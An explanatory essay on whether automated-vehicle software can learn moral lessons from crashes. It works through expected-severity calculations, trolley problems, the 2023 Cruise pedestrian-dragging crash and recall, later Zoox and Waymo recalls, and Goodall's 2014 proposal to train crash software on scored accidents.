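# Whether machines can learn moral lessons from programmed accident decisions

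## Accident decisions made in advance, and what learning from them means

A self-driving car, or automated vehicle, uses software to steer, accelerate and brake without a human driver. Waymo reports more than 200 million miles of such driving. Some of these cars crash, and even perfect sensors would not prevent every crash, because other people on the road are unpredictable. When the software can no longer rule out harm, the car still has to brake, swerve or hold its course. This choice is the accident decision, and long before the trip began, code or training had settled how the car would make it.

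Engineers already use crashes to improve the software. Whether a machine can gain moral knowledge from them is a harder question, and the answer depends on what evidence a crash provides.

### Deciding before the crash

A human driver in an emergency has a second or two to react. Lin (2016), in *Why Ethics Matters for Autonomous Cars*, describes a driver who swerves away from a small animal into oncoming traffic and kills a family. Prosecutors would probably not charge that driver for the reaction alone, because it involved no forethought or bad intent. Programmers have time to think, so Lin, a philosopher, concludes that they and manufacturers must make better decisions than a startled person would. The law may also come to treat human and programmed decisions differently. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Can You Program Ethics Into a Self-Driving Car?*, courts do not ask a panicking driver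 for reasons, but it becomes fair to ask for them once a robot is driving.

The car reads its sensors and compares possible paths on the spot, faster and more precisely than a person could. But it ranks those paths using logic written months or years earlier, as the transport researcher Goodall (2014) pointed out in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*.

That logic need not be a hand-written rule. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a trained model that generates the car's path and a separate onboard layer that checks it. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) reports that Waymo's competitors increasingly rely on "end-to-end" systems, in which one model turns sensor data directly into steering commands. Nobody could point to a line of code in such a system that covers cyclists, but people still chose the training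 examples and the scoring before the crash. Machine-learning researchers call the resulting mapping from situations to actions a policy.

Some philosophers doubt that there is much to decide. Nyholm (2023) reports two such arguments in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*. Johannes Himmelreich holds that a car moving too fast to avoid a crash is also moving too fast for its software to make a meaningful choice. Rebecca Davnall holds that hard braking is always the safest response for a car in working order, which would make the ethics of crashing much simpler. Lin offers ordinary counterexamples, such as a wet road or a truck close behind. Always braking hard is also an accident decision that somebody made in advance, and it affects anyone in the vehicle behind.

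### What makes the decision moral

In a hypothetical case, a car with one passenger is driving down a narrow street when a cyclist pulls out around a parked van. The car can brake in its lane and perhaps hit the cyclist, or swerve and perhaps hit a wall, endangering the passenger. It brakes, strikes the cyclist and breaks her leg.

Goodall wrote down a simple form of the calculation that might lie behind such a choice. For each path, the software lists the possible outcomes, multiplies the severity of each by its probability on that path, and adds up the results:

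f(X) = Σ s(x) · P(x | X)

Here X is the set of possible outcomes of a path, s(x) is the severity of outcome x, and P(x | X) is its probability if the car takes that path. The car takes the path with the lowest total. Suppose the software estimates a 5% chance of injuring the cyclist by braking and a 10% chance of injuring the passenger by swerving, and counts each injury as 100 points. Braking scores 5 and swerving scores 10, so the car brakes.

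Estimating the probabilities is technically hard, while scoring severity is morally hard because assigning those two scores of 100 means weighing one person's injury against another's. Lin argues that people have to stipulate such values and, ideally, agree on them, because no scientist or engineer can discover them.

In a strict dilemma, every available option harms someone or breaks a moral requirement. Few drivers ever face one, but Goodall (2016), in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management*, finds the same kind of trade-off in ordinary driving. One patent describes a car that travels between a large truck and a small car and keeps closer to the small car, since a collision with it would do less damage overall. Over millions of miles, this shifts some crashes from truck drivers to the drivers of small cars, who were never consulted. Another patent, awarded to Google, gives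 sample penalties of 100,000 for hitting a pedestrian, 20,000 for a collision with an oncoming vehicle and 10 for losing a camera's view. These figures are only illustrations, but any working system of this type needs figures that rank harms.

### Two lessons from one injury

The developer might learn two kinds of lesson from the cyclist's broken leg. A factual lesson corrects a belief about the world. Perhaps the software misjudged how cyclists move around parked vans, and the real chance of injury under braking was 20%. A value lesson corrects a judgment about what is better or worse, such as how a risk to the passenger compares with a risk to the cyclist.

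With the corrected probability, and with both injuries still at 100 points, braking scores 20 and swerving scores 10, so the car should now swerve. A factual lesson can therefore reverse the behaviour without any change in values. If another developer counts a passenger's injury at three times a cyclist's, however, swerving scores 30 and that developer's car still brakes. On the corrected figures, braking comes out ahead only if the passenger's injury weighs more than twice as much as the cyclist's, up from more than half as much on the old figures. The crash data moved this threshold, but they contain no information about which side of it a developer should be on.

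Even the factual lesson requires more than one injury. A 5% risk produces an injury one time in twenty, so this crash is compatible with a good estimate. The quality of a decision depends on what the software could have known, not on the outcome. The developer also doesn't know what would have happened had the car swerved, though simulation can supply a guess.

Developers learn nothing new about value from the injury itself. People already knew that a broken leg is bad, and knowing this does not help to rank a cyclist's leg against a passenger's. A public outcry after the crash would be better evidence about values, but the developer would then be learning from people's judgement of the injury, and two publics could judge the same injury differently. Goodall divides the work in much the same way in the 2016 paper, saying that developers can update the probabilities from recent experience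 and adjust the magnitudes to match society's preferences.

### Four steps from crash to changed behaviour

Learning either kind of lesson takes four steps: recording the decision, judging it by some standard, generalising to other cases, and changing behaviour.

The record has to include what the software detected and which options it evaluated. If the car stored only its speed and the moment of impact, nobody could tell whether the software had evaluated the swerve and rejected it or had never detected the cyclist. Investigators can trace an explicit risk calculation fairly easily after a crash, but trained models are harder to interpret. In PBS's *Can Autonomous Cars Learn to be Moral?*, the robotics researcher Aaron Steinfeld suggests reconstructing their decisions from stored data, as investigators do with an aeroplane's black box. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft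 global regulation on automated driving systems* describes a draft UN regulation that would make such on-board recording compulsory.

An evaluative standard is the rule, score or human judgement that somebody uses to call an outcome good or bad. Waymo uses a model called the Critic to look for poor driving on the road and in simulation. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), the Critic covers safety, traffic law and braking comfort, and without it the driving software would risk "grading its own homework". The two are only partly separate, because the same underlying model powers both, according to the company's 2025 account. When the Critic finds fault with the braking, it also applies a standard that people at Waymo tuned. Judging an outcome also involves credit assignment, which means working out which decision, if any, led to it.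 The fault may lie in the braking, in the speed five seconds earlier, or with whoever parked a van in the way.

A sound lesson can go wrong when it is generalised. Software that learned only about this street and this van would gain almost nothing, but if it learned to swerve for every bicycle, it would soon hurt somebody else. Lessons about values are even harder to generalise. Suppose the developer decides that the cyclist should have had priority because a steel shell protected the passenger. Should a motorcyclist also have priority, or a cyclist who has just run a red light? Nyholm sets out arguments by Antti Kauppinen and Frances Kamm that a person whose recklessness created the danger may be liable to bear more of the risk. Software cannot learn to make that distinction from a crash record with no information about fault.

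Then somebody has to change how the car behaves. After one of its cars hit a bus in 2016, Google promised software that would better predict what buses would do. After a driver died when his Tesla failed to distinguish a white truck from the bright sky, Tesla promised sensors that would detect white trucks on sunny days. Cruise, a robotaxi company, changed its software after a crash in October 2023. The Google and Tesla promises, which Nyholm recounts, concern factual lessons, and neither company announced a new view of whose injury matters more.

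### Who does the learning

"The car learned from the crash" can mean at least three things. The first is that the vehicle itself learns while driving. In a weak sense it does this constantly, because its software keeps revising its estimate of where a cyclist is heading. The PBS article predicted a lasting kind of learning, in which cars would continuously update their standards of acceptable driving, but Waymo's published process has no such step. Under that process, a car that hit a cyclist would still have the same policy when it met the next one. Keeping the policy fixed makes sense, because nobody could test a car that rewrote its own priorities after each injury.

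A fleet's software learns when its developer retrains it. Waymo describes a loop in which the Critic flags poor driving, the company generates better alternatives and uses them as training data, and the new version goes through simulation and a safety review before it reaches the road. One cyclist's injury could therefore change how thousands of other cars drive. Waymo is describing its own product here, and it doesn't say how it weighs one person's risk against another's.

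The engineers and public authorities who rewrite the rules are the third possible learner. Engineers can change the severity scores or the Critic's standard, and an authority can forbid a developer to favour passengers. Authorities need to know about crashes to do this well. UN rules on automated driving, which UN News (2026) reported in June, require manufacturers to monitor their vehicles' performance continuously and report on it after deployment. People can also revise a value openly and give reasons for it, which makes them the most natural learners of a value lesson. Whether a fleet's software can take over any of this work depends on how it learns.

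### How machines learn

A conventional program follows a fixed list of commands, while a machine-learning system adjusts its behaviour when it receives new data. Three machine-learning methods matter for crash decisions.

In supervised learning, developers give the system examples with the right answers, and it learns to produce similar answers for new cases. An engineer might label the cyclist case "should have swerved". AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best players at the board game Go, began its training in roughly this way, on millions of positions from human games.

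AlphaGo then played against itself repeatedly, a form of reinforcement learning. In this method, a system tries out actions and receives a reward, a number it is trained to maximise. Waymo uses the method in simulation, where a bad manoeuvre injures nobody. In Go, the reward is easy to define because everyone knows what counts as winning. Ethics has "no clear goal" of that sort, Lin writes in Stanford CIS's *Self-Driving Cars Will Teach Themselves to Save Lives—But Also Take Them*. The goal could be to save the most lives, or to avoid responsibility for a killing.

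Developers can try to get around the missing goal with a method called learning from human preferences. People look at two options, say a clip of the car braking and a clip of it swerving, and pick the one they think is better. Developers train a preference model to predict those choices and use its score as the reward for the driving software. The software can learn a lesson about values this way, but the lesson comes from the people who chose, so it matters a good deal who they were and what they knew about the cyclist.

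### Utilitarian and deontological ethics, and the trolley problem

All three methods need somebody to supply labels, rewards or choices, and people disagree about what those should favour. In *The ethics of crashes with self-driving cars*, Nyholm (2018) asks whether cars should put their owners first, minimise total harm or follow some other principle.

Utilitarianism holds that the right action is the one with the best consequences overall, counting everyone's welfare equally, so in an accident it favours minimising harm. It leads naturally to cost-benefit reasoning, which picks the option with the best expected balance of consequences even where a moral rule forbids it. Lin imagines a car on a cliff road that meets a school bus partly in its lane. If a collision gives each of the 30 people involved a one-in-three chance of dying, the expected number of deaths is ten. Driving off the cliff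 kills only the car's occupant, so a car programmed on utilitarian principles would do that.

Deontologists judge an action by whether it respects duties and rights, regardless of the total harm or benefit. One might say that the manufacturer owes a special duty to the passenger who trusted the car, and another that the passenger should bear the danger because they brought it into the street.

Minimising harm and following rules both produce awkward results in software. A car that always minimises harm, and must hit one of two motorcyclists, will hit the one wearing a helmet, so he is worse off for being careful. Goodall discusses a rule-based design that ranks avoiding pedestrians and cyclists first, other vehicles second and objects third. Such a car might accelerate for a 1% chance of missing another vehicle instead of slowing down and having a much milder crash.

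The trolley problem is the best-known test of these intuitions. Philippa Foot introduced it in 1967, and Judith Jarvis Thomson later developed and named it. In the standard version, a runaway tram is heading for five people, and a bystander can pull a switch to divert it onto a track where it will kill one. Many people who would pull the switch would refuse to push a heavy man off a footbridge to stop the tram, though the same number of people would die. Philosophers want to know what could justify treating the two cases differently.

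Real crashes differ from trolley cases in important ways. A developer works with probabilities, whereas the bystander in a trolley case knows exactly what each option will do. The thought experiment also leaves out legal and moral responsibility, which can't be ignored in an actual crash. Nyholm explains that Geoff Keeling still defends the comparison by likening trolley cases to the ideal gas law in physics, a simplification that is useful without describing any real gas. Trolley cases are useful for testing claims about learning from outcomes because all the facts are known, including who will die, and people still disagree about what the bystander should do.

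## The Cruise crash of October 2023 and the software change that followed

On 2 October 2023, a robotaxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco. Its software had already lost track of her, whereas in a trolley case everyone knows who is in the trolley's path. The car stopped briefly, then drove off with her underneath it. Within weeks, Cruise had changed the software so that a car in the same position would stay where it was. Few crashes have left such a full public record of how a developer changed its software after an injury.

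### The crash

The robotaxi had nobody inside. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructed its movements from two investigations that Cruise commissioned, one by a law firm and one by the engineering consultancy Exponent. The car was waiting at a red light next to a Nissan with a human driver. Just after the light turned green, a woman started to cross on the far side of the junction, against the pedestrian signal. She cleared the robotaxi's lane but stopped in front of the Nissan because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph, and its driver fled.

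Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), filed with the US vehicle-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), states that the Nissan threw the woman directly in front of the robotaxi. The robotaxi moved to the right and braked hard but still struck her. She went under the front left wheel, but the software classified the impact as lateral, as if something had hit the side of the car, and commanded the car to pull over out of traffic.

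The robotaxi stopped 1.78 seconds after hitting the woman and set off again about 0.05 seconds later. It dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. The pullover manoeuvre could have gone on for 100 feet, but a front wheel spun as her body resisted the car's motion, and the software responded to the loss of grip by slowing the car to a stop. Remote assistants in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, when it was already pulling over. The woman survived with severe injuries.

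Several earlier decisions also contributed to the harm. While the woman was crossing its lane, the robotaxi sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph because a trained model predicted that she would be out of the way in time. Koopman, who works on the safety of automated vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, thinks speeding up may have broken California's rule on slowing down for people in crosswalks. The software was tracking the woman and the Nissan but did not account for a possible collision between them. When she entered the robotaxi's lane, the software took about half a second to command the brakes, and braking at once would have avoided hitting her. Cruise wrote in its summary of the investigations that its car "unavoidably struck her". The recall dealt only with what the car did after the impact.

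### Clearing the road or staying still

After a collision, Cruise's software either pulled the car over or kept it in place, depending on who else was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed.

Pulling over can make sense because a car stopped in a traffic lane may be hit by another vehicle and holds up everyone behind it, including fire engines. San Francisco's emergency services had made dozens of complaints about robotaxis blocking roads and obstructing emergency responses. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (Koopman, 2024) suggests that Cruise may have programmed the immediate pull-over in response to such criticism, but this is a guess. The only reason the investigators gave for the design was that it was meant to reach a "minimal risk condition", the industry's term for a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, though not necessarily to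 the minimum.

The main reason for the car to stay still is that somebody may be under it or against it, where its sensors work poorly. Waiting delays many people a little and adds some risk of a second collision, but moving could maim one person. Somebody at Cruise had to weigh these harms, or at least approve a rule that balanced them.

The severity calculation that Goodall wrote down for crashes also works for this choice. Let p be the probability that somebody is under or against the car, D the harm of moving if they are, and S the harm of staying in the lane. Ignoring smaller effects, the car should pull over only if

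p · D < S, which is the same as p < S / D

Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer sets S at 1 and D at 1,000. The car should then move only if the chance that somebody is underneath is below 0.1%. The chance may well be that low after a light scrape along the door, but it is far higher after the car has run over a pedestrian. If the software mistakes the second event for the first, the car will pull over anyway, so this developer's car would have dragged the woman even though the developer counted her injury as a thousand times worse than a blocked lane. Cruise's software may have used a fixed rule for each type of collision instead of a sum, but with either method, good values give no protection if the software misidentifies the event.

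### From the crash to the recall

In a software recall, the manufacturer files a public report with NHTSA that describes the defect and the remedy, then installs a new version without bringing the cars back to a workshop. Cruise had no customers to notify because it and General Motors owned every car.

Cruise started investigating immediately and found that the car had pulled over because its collision-detection software had misread the impact. To estimate how often the mistake might recur, engineers reviewed the company's past driving data and ran extensive simulations of comparable situations. The work took about three weeks, which Cruise attributed to the rare circumstances and the breadth of the review.

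They finished on 23 October. On 26 October, Cruise estimated how often a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur, and it paused its driverless fleet. On 2 November it submitted the recall report (NHTSA number 23E-086), which covered 950 units of driverless software. Cruise said that with the update, its car "would have remained stationary" on 2 October. It had already installed the update in test cars with human supervisors and promised to install it in the driverless fleet before returning those cars to service.

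Cruise's driverless cars kept running for most of this period. According to Luu's published notes on the law firm's report, safety and engineering staff asked the day after the crash whether to ground the fleet, and the chief executive and chief operating officer said no. The chief executive correctly called the crash an "extremely rare event", but for 24 days a Cruise car that ran over somebody in the same way might have dragged them too.

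### What Cruise learned about facts and values

The factual lesson was that the software had classified a frontal collision as a lateral one, and could make the same mistake whenever a pedestrian was low on the ground in front of the car. Cruise's engineers learned this from the crash data and simulations. Exponent reached the same conclusion and also found an error in the car's map, which didn't show that the car was already in the outermost lane. Cruise then built the main lesson into the software through the update.

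A natural value lesson to draw from the crash is "when in doubt, do not move", but it is much harder to show that Cruise or its software learned it. In the recall report, Cruise described pulling over as "not the desired post-collision response" in such cases. So the company already wanted its cars to stay still after running somebody over, but the software had failed to recognise that this had happened. Cruise described the remedy simply as an update to the collision-detection subsystem. The company could have delivered everything it promised either by only improving the classification or by making the car stay put whenever the classification was uncertain.

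The two updates would make a car behave differently in the next ambiguous case. Suppose the car has hit something, has just lost track of a pedestrian, and estimates a 95% chance that the impact was lateral. With the first update it would accept the most likely label and pull over, while with the second it would wait.

Waiting may not require new values, however. If the remaining 5% is the chance that somebody is under the car, it is 50 times the 0.1% limit in the earlier example, so the developer who set that limit should already want the car to wait. Part of the apparent moral lesson is therefore about taking doubt into account. The values would change only if the developer altered the ratio of S to D, for example by deciding that a blocked fire engine matters less than the company had assumed. Nothing Cruise published about the recall mentions such a decision.

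Koopman did openly state a lesson about values. Because the technology is so immature, he thinks it unwise to let software move a car after an injury crash without a human driver's input or a very fast response from a remote operator. In his other paper, he argues that a brief wait for remote assistance is justified "regardless of public pressure to minimize road disruptions". Exponent had conceded that an alert human driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without checking. People already held one another to that standard, so they could see that the machine had fallen short of it as soon as they knew the facts.

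### Waiting for thirty crashes

Cruise estimated that a collision of this kind, with a risk of serious injury, could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles on average. Imagine a developer who wants to learn from real outcomes alone and waits for 30 such collisions:

30 × 10 million = 300 million miles

30 × 100 million = 3 billion miles

If 950 cars each drove 100 miles a day, they would need almost nine years to cover the shorter distance and about 87 years to cover the longer one. Thirty cases is also a small sample. The random error in a count of 30 independent events is about 18% (the square root of 30, divided by 30), and the developer would still have to divide the cases by speed, road and the person's position. Thirty people would have been at risk of serious injury so that the software could improve.

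A clean record is weak evidence about risks this rare. The crash was Cruise's first pedestrian injury in more than 5 million miles, according to Luu. At the rates Cruise estimated, 5 million miles would contain between 0.05 and 0.5 such events on average, so the chance of at least one would be between 5% and 39%. Before October 2023, Cruise could easily have concluded from its record that the post-collision software worked, when the situation that would expose the fault had not yet come up.

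Testing the repair on the road would be just as slow. A statistical rule of thumb is that if nothing goes wrong in N miles, we can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3 in N. Showing that the updated software drags people less than once in 100 million miles would therefore take 300 million miles without a case, and any major software change during that time would weaken the result.

Developers can learn from near misses instead, which are far more common. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), the agency's summary of its investigation, lists 1,113 reports from Cruise of conflicts with pedestrians. Only five of them were collisions, and three caused injuries. Cruise could learn a good deal from those reports about avoiding pedestrians, but very little about what to do with a person under the car, because that question arises only after a collision.

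Developers can simulate as many post-crash scenes as they want, but only if somebody thinks of creating them. Cruise had apparently not trained its software on images of legs sticking out from under the car, although a side camera showed the woman's legs throughout. During the company's first analysis, staff called the scenario an "insane hypothetical". Koopman disagrees because cars do sometimes throw pedestrians into other lanes. He recommends hazard analysis, in which engineers list in advance what could go wrong and decide how the car should respond. An engineer who had considered that somebody might be under the car would not have needed crash data to see that it shouldn't drive off.

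### What Cruise told the regulators

Cruise briefed city, state and federal officials the day after the crash. In a report that Cruise (2024) filed with the California Public Utilities Commission, the law firm Quinn Emanuel found that more than 100 employees had learned of the dragging before those meetings. Cruise played, or tried to play, a 45-second video that showed the dragging. Connection problems probably disrupted the video in three meetings, and Cruise's staff did not point out the dragging. Journalists saw a clip that stopped before the robotaxi hit the woman. Cruise's first two written reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging.

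Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead regulators. But the firm was working for Cruise and General Motors, and it interviewed no regulators.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned, and Cruise dismissed nine executives and laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). By January 2025, when NHTSA closed its investigation, Cruise had stopped operating and none of its driving software was running on public roads.

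These penalties were a poor guide to how the car should have behaved. Koopman argues that the department suspended the permits more because it felt duped than because of the crash. A company that treated the lost permits as feedback would learn the useful lesson of briefing regulators fully, but little about when a car should move after a collision. The same failure of credit assignment can occur when a machine learns from rewards.

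### Two later recalls

The Cruise findings were public by January 2024, but they did not prevent a similar mistake at another company. On 8 May 2025, an e-scooter rider ran into a stopped Zoox robotaxi in San Francisco and fell to the ground beside it. The robotaxi then started to move but did not touch the rider. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), Zoox explained that at very low speeds its software could lose track of a person lying next to the car. The company paused all driverless driving, found the cause, tested a correction in simulation and with real vehicles, and had updated the 270 recalled vehicles by 21 May. Zoox learned a factual lesson much like Cruise's, but from a near miss.

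Waymo's recall of December 2025 makes a better comparison on values, because its engineers had to put one aim above another. American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm, since children may be crossing. Waymo's cars stopped, but some set off again too early. Waymo explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that it had designed its cars to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. In August 2025 it released software with a new method for predicting what other road users would do. With that version, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and drove on to clear the road.

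Like the Cruise robotaxi, Waymo's cars could either clear the way or stay still. The fault also began with an error, this time an incorrect prediction about whether the car was blocking the bus. Waymo could have corrected only the prediction, but it reported that the updated software no longer ranks moving out of the way above staying still for a school bus with its signals on. Cruise's description of its remedy included no such explicit ordering of two aims.

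Waymo took this ordering from traffic law, in which legislators had already settled that a driver must wait. No injury prompted the change, because none of the cars hit anybody. Waymo's own monitoring picked up the first known case on 22 September, and the cars received 12 citations for the behaviour over the following weeks. Engineers traced the fault in October, and Waymo installed the correction in all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November.

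The violations continued. On 12 January 2026 a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. According to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by federal accident investigators at the NTSB, the car sent a prompt to a remote assistant in Michigan, asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The car had stopped correctly and waited for a human, much as Koopman recommends after a crash, but the human gave it wrong information.

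NHTSA opened a new inquiry in November 2026 into whether the recall had worked. Most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had completed the remedy, according to CNA's *US opens new probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. Investigators have yet to establish what caused the later violations. If the cars were again moving to get out of the way, the new priority did not generalise to every bus stop. If they were acting on wrong information, as in Austin, the priority may be sound.

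## Goodall's 2014 proposal to train crash software on scored accidents

Cruise and Waymo each fixed a particular fault after it appeared on the road. In 2014 Noah Goodall, a research scientist at Virginia's state transport research centre, had proposed a more general method. People would study recorded and simulated crashes and score how ethical each possible response was. A neural network, a model made of many connected nodes, would then learn from their scores. Goodall called the plan theoretical because cars that could drive themselves for a whole trip were not yet on sale.

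### Why perfect sensors are not enough

Goodall begins by claiming that even a faultless automated vehicle will sometimes crash. Roboticists call a situation an "inevitable collision state" when every path open to a robot ends in a collision. For example, a car may be waiting at a red light, surrounded by queued vehicles, when a distracted truck driver approaches from behind. The car may detect the truck perfectly and still be unable to get out of its way.

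Ordinary traffic makes it impractical for a car to avoid every position that might turn into such a state. In *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2014), a companion chapter, Goodall describes the "flying pass", in which a driver speeds towards a stopped queue and moves into a turning lane at the last moment. Until the lane change, this looks like the start of a rear-end crash. A car that reacted to every such approach would take evasive action many times a day and become a danger itself. Crashes would also continue without human drivers. In 2000, the United States had 256,000 crashes involving wildlife, 73,000 involving pedestrians and 51,000 involving cyclists.

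Handing control to a person would rarely help, so the software has to choose. American road-design guidance allows drivers 7 to 14 seconds to notice and react to an unusual situation at 100 km/h, and many crashes develop faster than that.

### Three paths on a bridge

In Goodall's main example, a car is on a two-lane bridge when an oncoming bus swerves into its lane. The car can veer left off the bridge, which guarantees a severe crash but involves no other vehicle. It can hit the bus head-on, which causes a moderate crash for both. Or it can try to squeeze past on the right. If the bus driver steers back in time, which is unlikely, everyone escapes unhurt. Otherwise the two vehicles collide at the corners, which tends to injure people more badly than a full frontal crash.

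The expected-severity formula from the cyclist example gives each path a total by multiplying the severity of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. Suppose that only the car's occupant and the bus driver are at risk. Using invented numbers, a severe injury counts 100 points, a moderate one counts 40, and the bus driver has a 20% chance of steering back.

| Path | Calculation | Moderate injury = 40 | Moderate injury = 60 |
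|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the bridge | one severe injury | 100 | 100 |
| Hit the bus head-on | two moderate injuries | 80 | 120 |
| Squeeze past | 80% chance of two severe injuries | 160 | 160 |

With the first set of weights, the car hits the bus. If the weight of a moderate injury rises from 40 to 60, the car drives off the bridge instead, although no probability has changed. The choice changes at 50 points, where two moderate injuries count as much as one severe injury. No archive of bridge crashes contains that number, but crash records could show how often bus drivers correct themselves. With the original weights, squeezing past becomes the best path once the chance of the driver doing so rises above 60%.

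Goodall calls this version of the formula primitive. A working one would also have to account for uncertainty in the software's estimates and for the number of people involved. He asks whether it should matter that the bus has one, two or three passengers, or that they are children. One more passenger with a moderate injury would bring the head-on crash to 120 points even under the original weights.

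Adding up harm may be the wrong method. Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, imagines a motorcyclist skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. If the automated car brakes, he will hit and kill the pedestrians, but if it accelerates into him, he will die and they will live. A car that minimises total severity has to accelerate. Keeling, a philosopher, thinks it is permissible for the car to brake, because killing a person differs morally from letting others die. A developer could build this into the formula by giving a death that the car causes a higher severity than one it fails to prevent, but somebody would have to decide how much higher.

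### Writing rules or learning from examples

Goodall also argues that there is no obvious way to put human morality into code. In top-down machine ethics, people write down the principles and the machine applies them. He tests this approach with Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to injure a human. A car that applied this law literally could not brake hard, because its passengers might get whiplash, and it might not leave the driveway at all. Programmers could add exceptions, but situations the exceptions didn't cover would keep arising.

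Minimising damage is easier to compute, but it leads to choices that many people would find repugnant. A car that measured damage in dollars would hit the cheaper of two vehicles. One that could recognise faces might steer towards young men, other things being equal, because they are more likely to survive. When two identical cars collide, a 70-year-old driver is three times as likely to die as a 20-year-old, and a woman is 28% more likely to die than a man of similar age.

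In the bottom-up approach, the machine learns from examples. Goodall compares this to automatic translation, where programs that learned from text did much better than programs built on experts' rules. Carnegie Mellon's ALVINN, an early self-driving system, learned to steer by watching a human driver for two minutes. A project funded by the US Army dealt more directly with ethics. Its "Metric of Evil" added up the evil in each consequence of a battlefield action. Experts rated a set of test cases, and the developers adjusted the program's weights until its output matched the ratings.

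Goodall proposed a hybrid system, which combines written rules with learning. More recently, *Addressing ethical challenges in automated vehicles* (Gros, 2024) recommended combining learned models with an explicit goal function. Keeling discusses a practical reason for such a combination, which is that philosophers tend to produce rules while engineers increasingly build networks that contain none.

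### The three phases

In Phase 1, developers, lawyers, transport engineers and ethicists would agree on rules and make them public. Under these rules, injury is preferable to death, property damage is preferable to injury, and vulnerable road users are protected first. If the rules left a tie, the car would use a safety score. As a starting point, Goodall suggests the values that medicine places on life, for instance when choosing transplant recipients. If the right action were still unclear, the car would brake and evade. On the bridge, every path risks injury and none is certain to kill anyone, so the rules alone would not settle the choice.

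In Phase 2, the neural network would train on simulations and on recordings of crashes and near-crashes, in which people had scored the possible actions and results as more or less ethical. Unlike a driver, the scorers could take their time. The Phase 1 rules would stay in force as limits, so scorers could not teach the car to injure a pedestrian to prevent damage to its bumper. The learning would concentrate on cases the rules don't cover, such as whether to leave the bridge or hit the bus.

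People who score results as well as actions may reward a bad choice that happened to turn out well. With the figures above, squeezing past the bus works one time in five. Scorers who rewarded a recording of one of those clean escapes would teach the network to take the path with the worst expected severity.

In Phase 3, researchers would extract approximate rules from the trained network and turn them into natural-language explanations of the system's decisions. After a crash on the bridge, the explanation might show that the network had misclassified a full bus as empty, or that it had ranked the car's occupant above everybody else. Engineers would need to correct the first fault with better detection and the second with different scores. Goodall argues that nobody can make sure a fault won't recur without knowing why it happened. He concedes that rules cannot represent every decision accurately,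 and that some may be too complicated to help.

Goodall compares the whole sequence to raising a child, where parents enforce limits while the child is still learning to think about right and wrong.

### The dangers Goodall names

A network that learns from human driving may copy what people do instead of what they think is right. For example, a driver might push a neighbouring car into oncoming traffic to avoid a collision. Few people would want software to do this, though many would understand the impulse. Scoring without time pressure is meant to address this problem, since the scorers judge what the driver should have done.

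Manufacturers also have a commercial reason to favour the people inside the car, who are their customers. Anyone could spot such a preference in a written rule, but in a complicated network, people might discover it only by analysing long-term crash trends, after it had harmed many people outside the car. Even then, the network's opacity would make the bias hard to prove, because any single crash could have another explanation.

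The last danger is narrow training data. Goodall compares a network trained on too few kinds of situation to an extremist, since it may learn morals that nobody intended. If cyclists appeared in the training scenes only when the next lane was empty, the network might learn that swerving around them is always right. Cruise's software had apparently never been trained on legs sticking out from under a car, and a gap in the moral examples could be just as easy to miss.

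Because of these problems, Goodall advises against using a learned system without human-designed rules around it. The rules can block obviously unethical actions, but they offer much less protection in the cases they don't cover, which he wants to leave to the network.

### Whether cars will ever face such choices

Critics reply that this effort would go into situations that hardly ever arise. Robohub's *Slow down that runaway ethical trolley* expresses the hope that choices among victims will be "remarkably rare" once automated vehicles are good enough, and recommends careful driving as the main answer. *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem Using Risk Theory and Vehicle Dynamics* goes further and argues for always braking in a straight line, because tyre grip and the car's information are limited. Under that rule, the car on the bridge would hit the bus whatever the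 severity weights.

Goodall disagrees about the physics. He thinks that at highway speeds a car often does better by braking and swerving together, or even by swerving and accelerating. Engineers could test much of this disagreement on a track.

His more general reply holds even if the critics are right about emergencies. A driver who speeds, or who crosses the centre line to give a cyclist more room, shifts risk from one person to another, and software has to make the same decisions on every trip. Safety can also conflict with the law or with reaching a destination, a problem Goodall later discussed in *More Than Trolleys* (2019). If a fallen branch blocks the lane, a sensible driver crosses the double yellow line when the road is clear, while a car that strictly obeyed the law would wait for somebody to remove the branch. Himmelreich, who doubts that cars will face true trolley cases, also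 discussed everyday driving in *Why mundane situations are more complex for self-driving cars* (2018).

This reply is convincing, but it creates a difficulty for Phase 2. Ordinary manoeuvres are far more common than crashes and harder to recognise as moral cases, because each carries only a tiny risk. A person watching a car pass a cyclist safely would struggle to say whether it should have left another 20 centimetres. An explicit calculation is better suited to such small risks, and later researchers have mostly used that approach.

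### Planners that distribute risk

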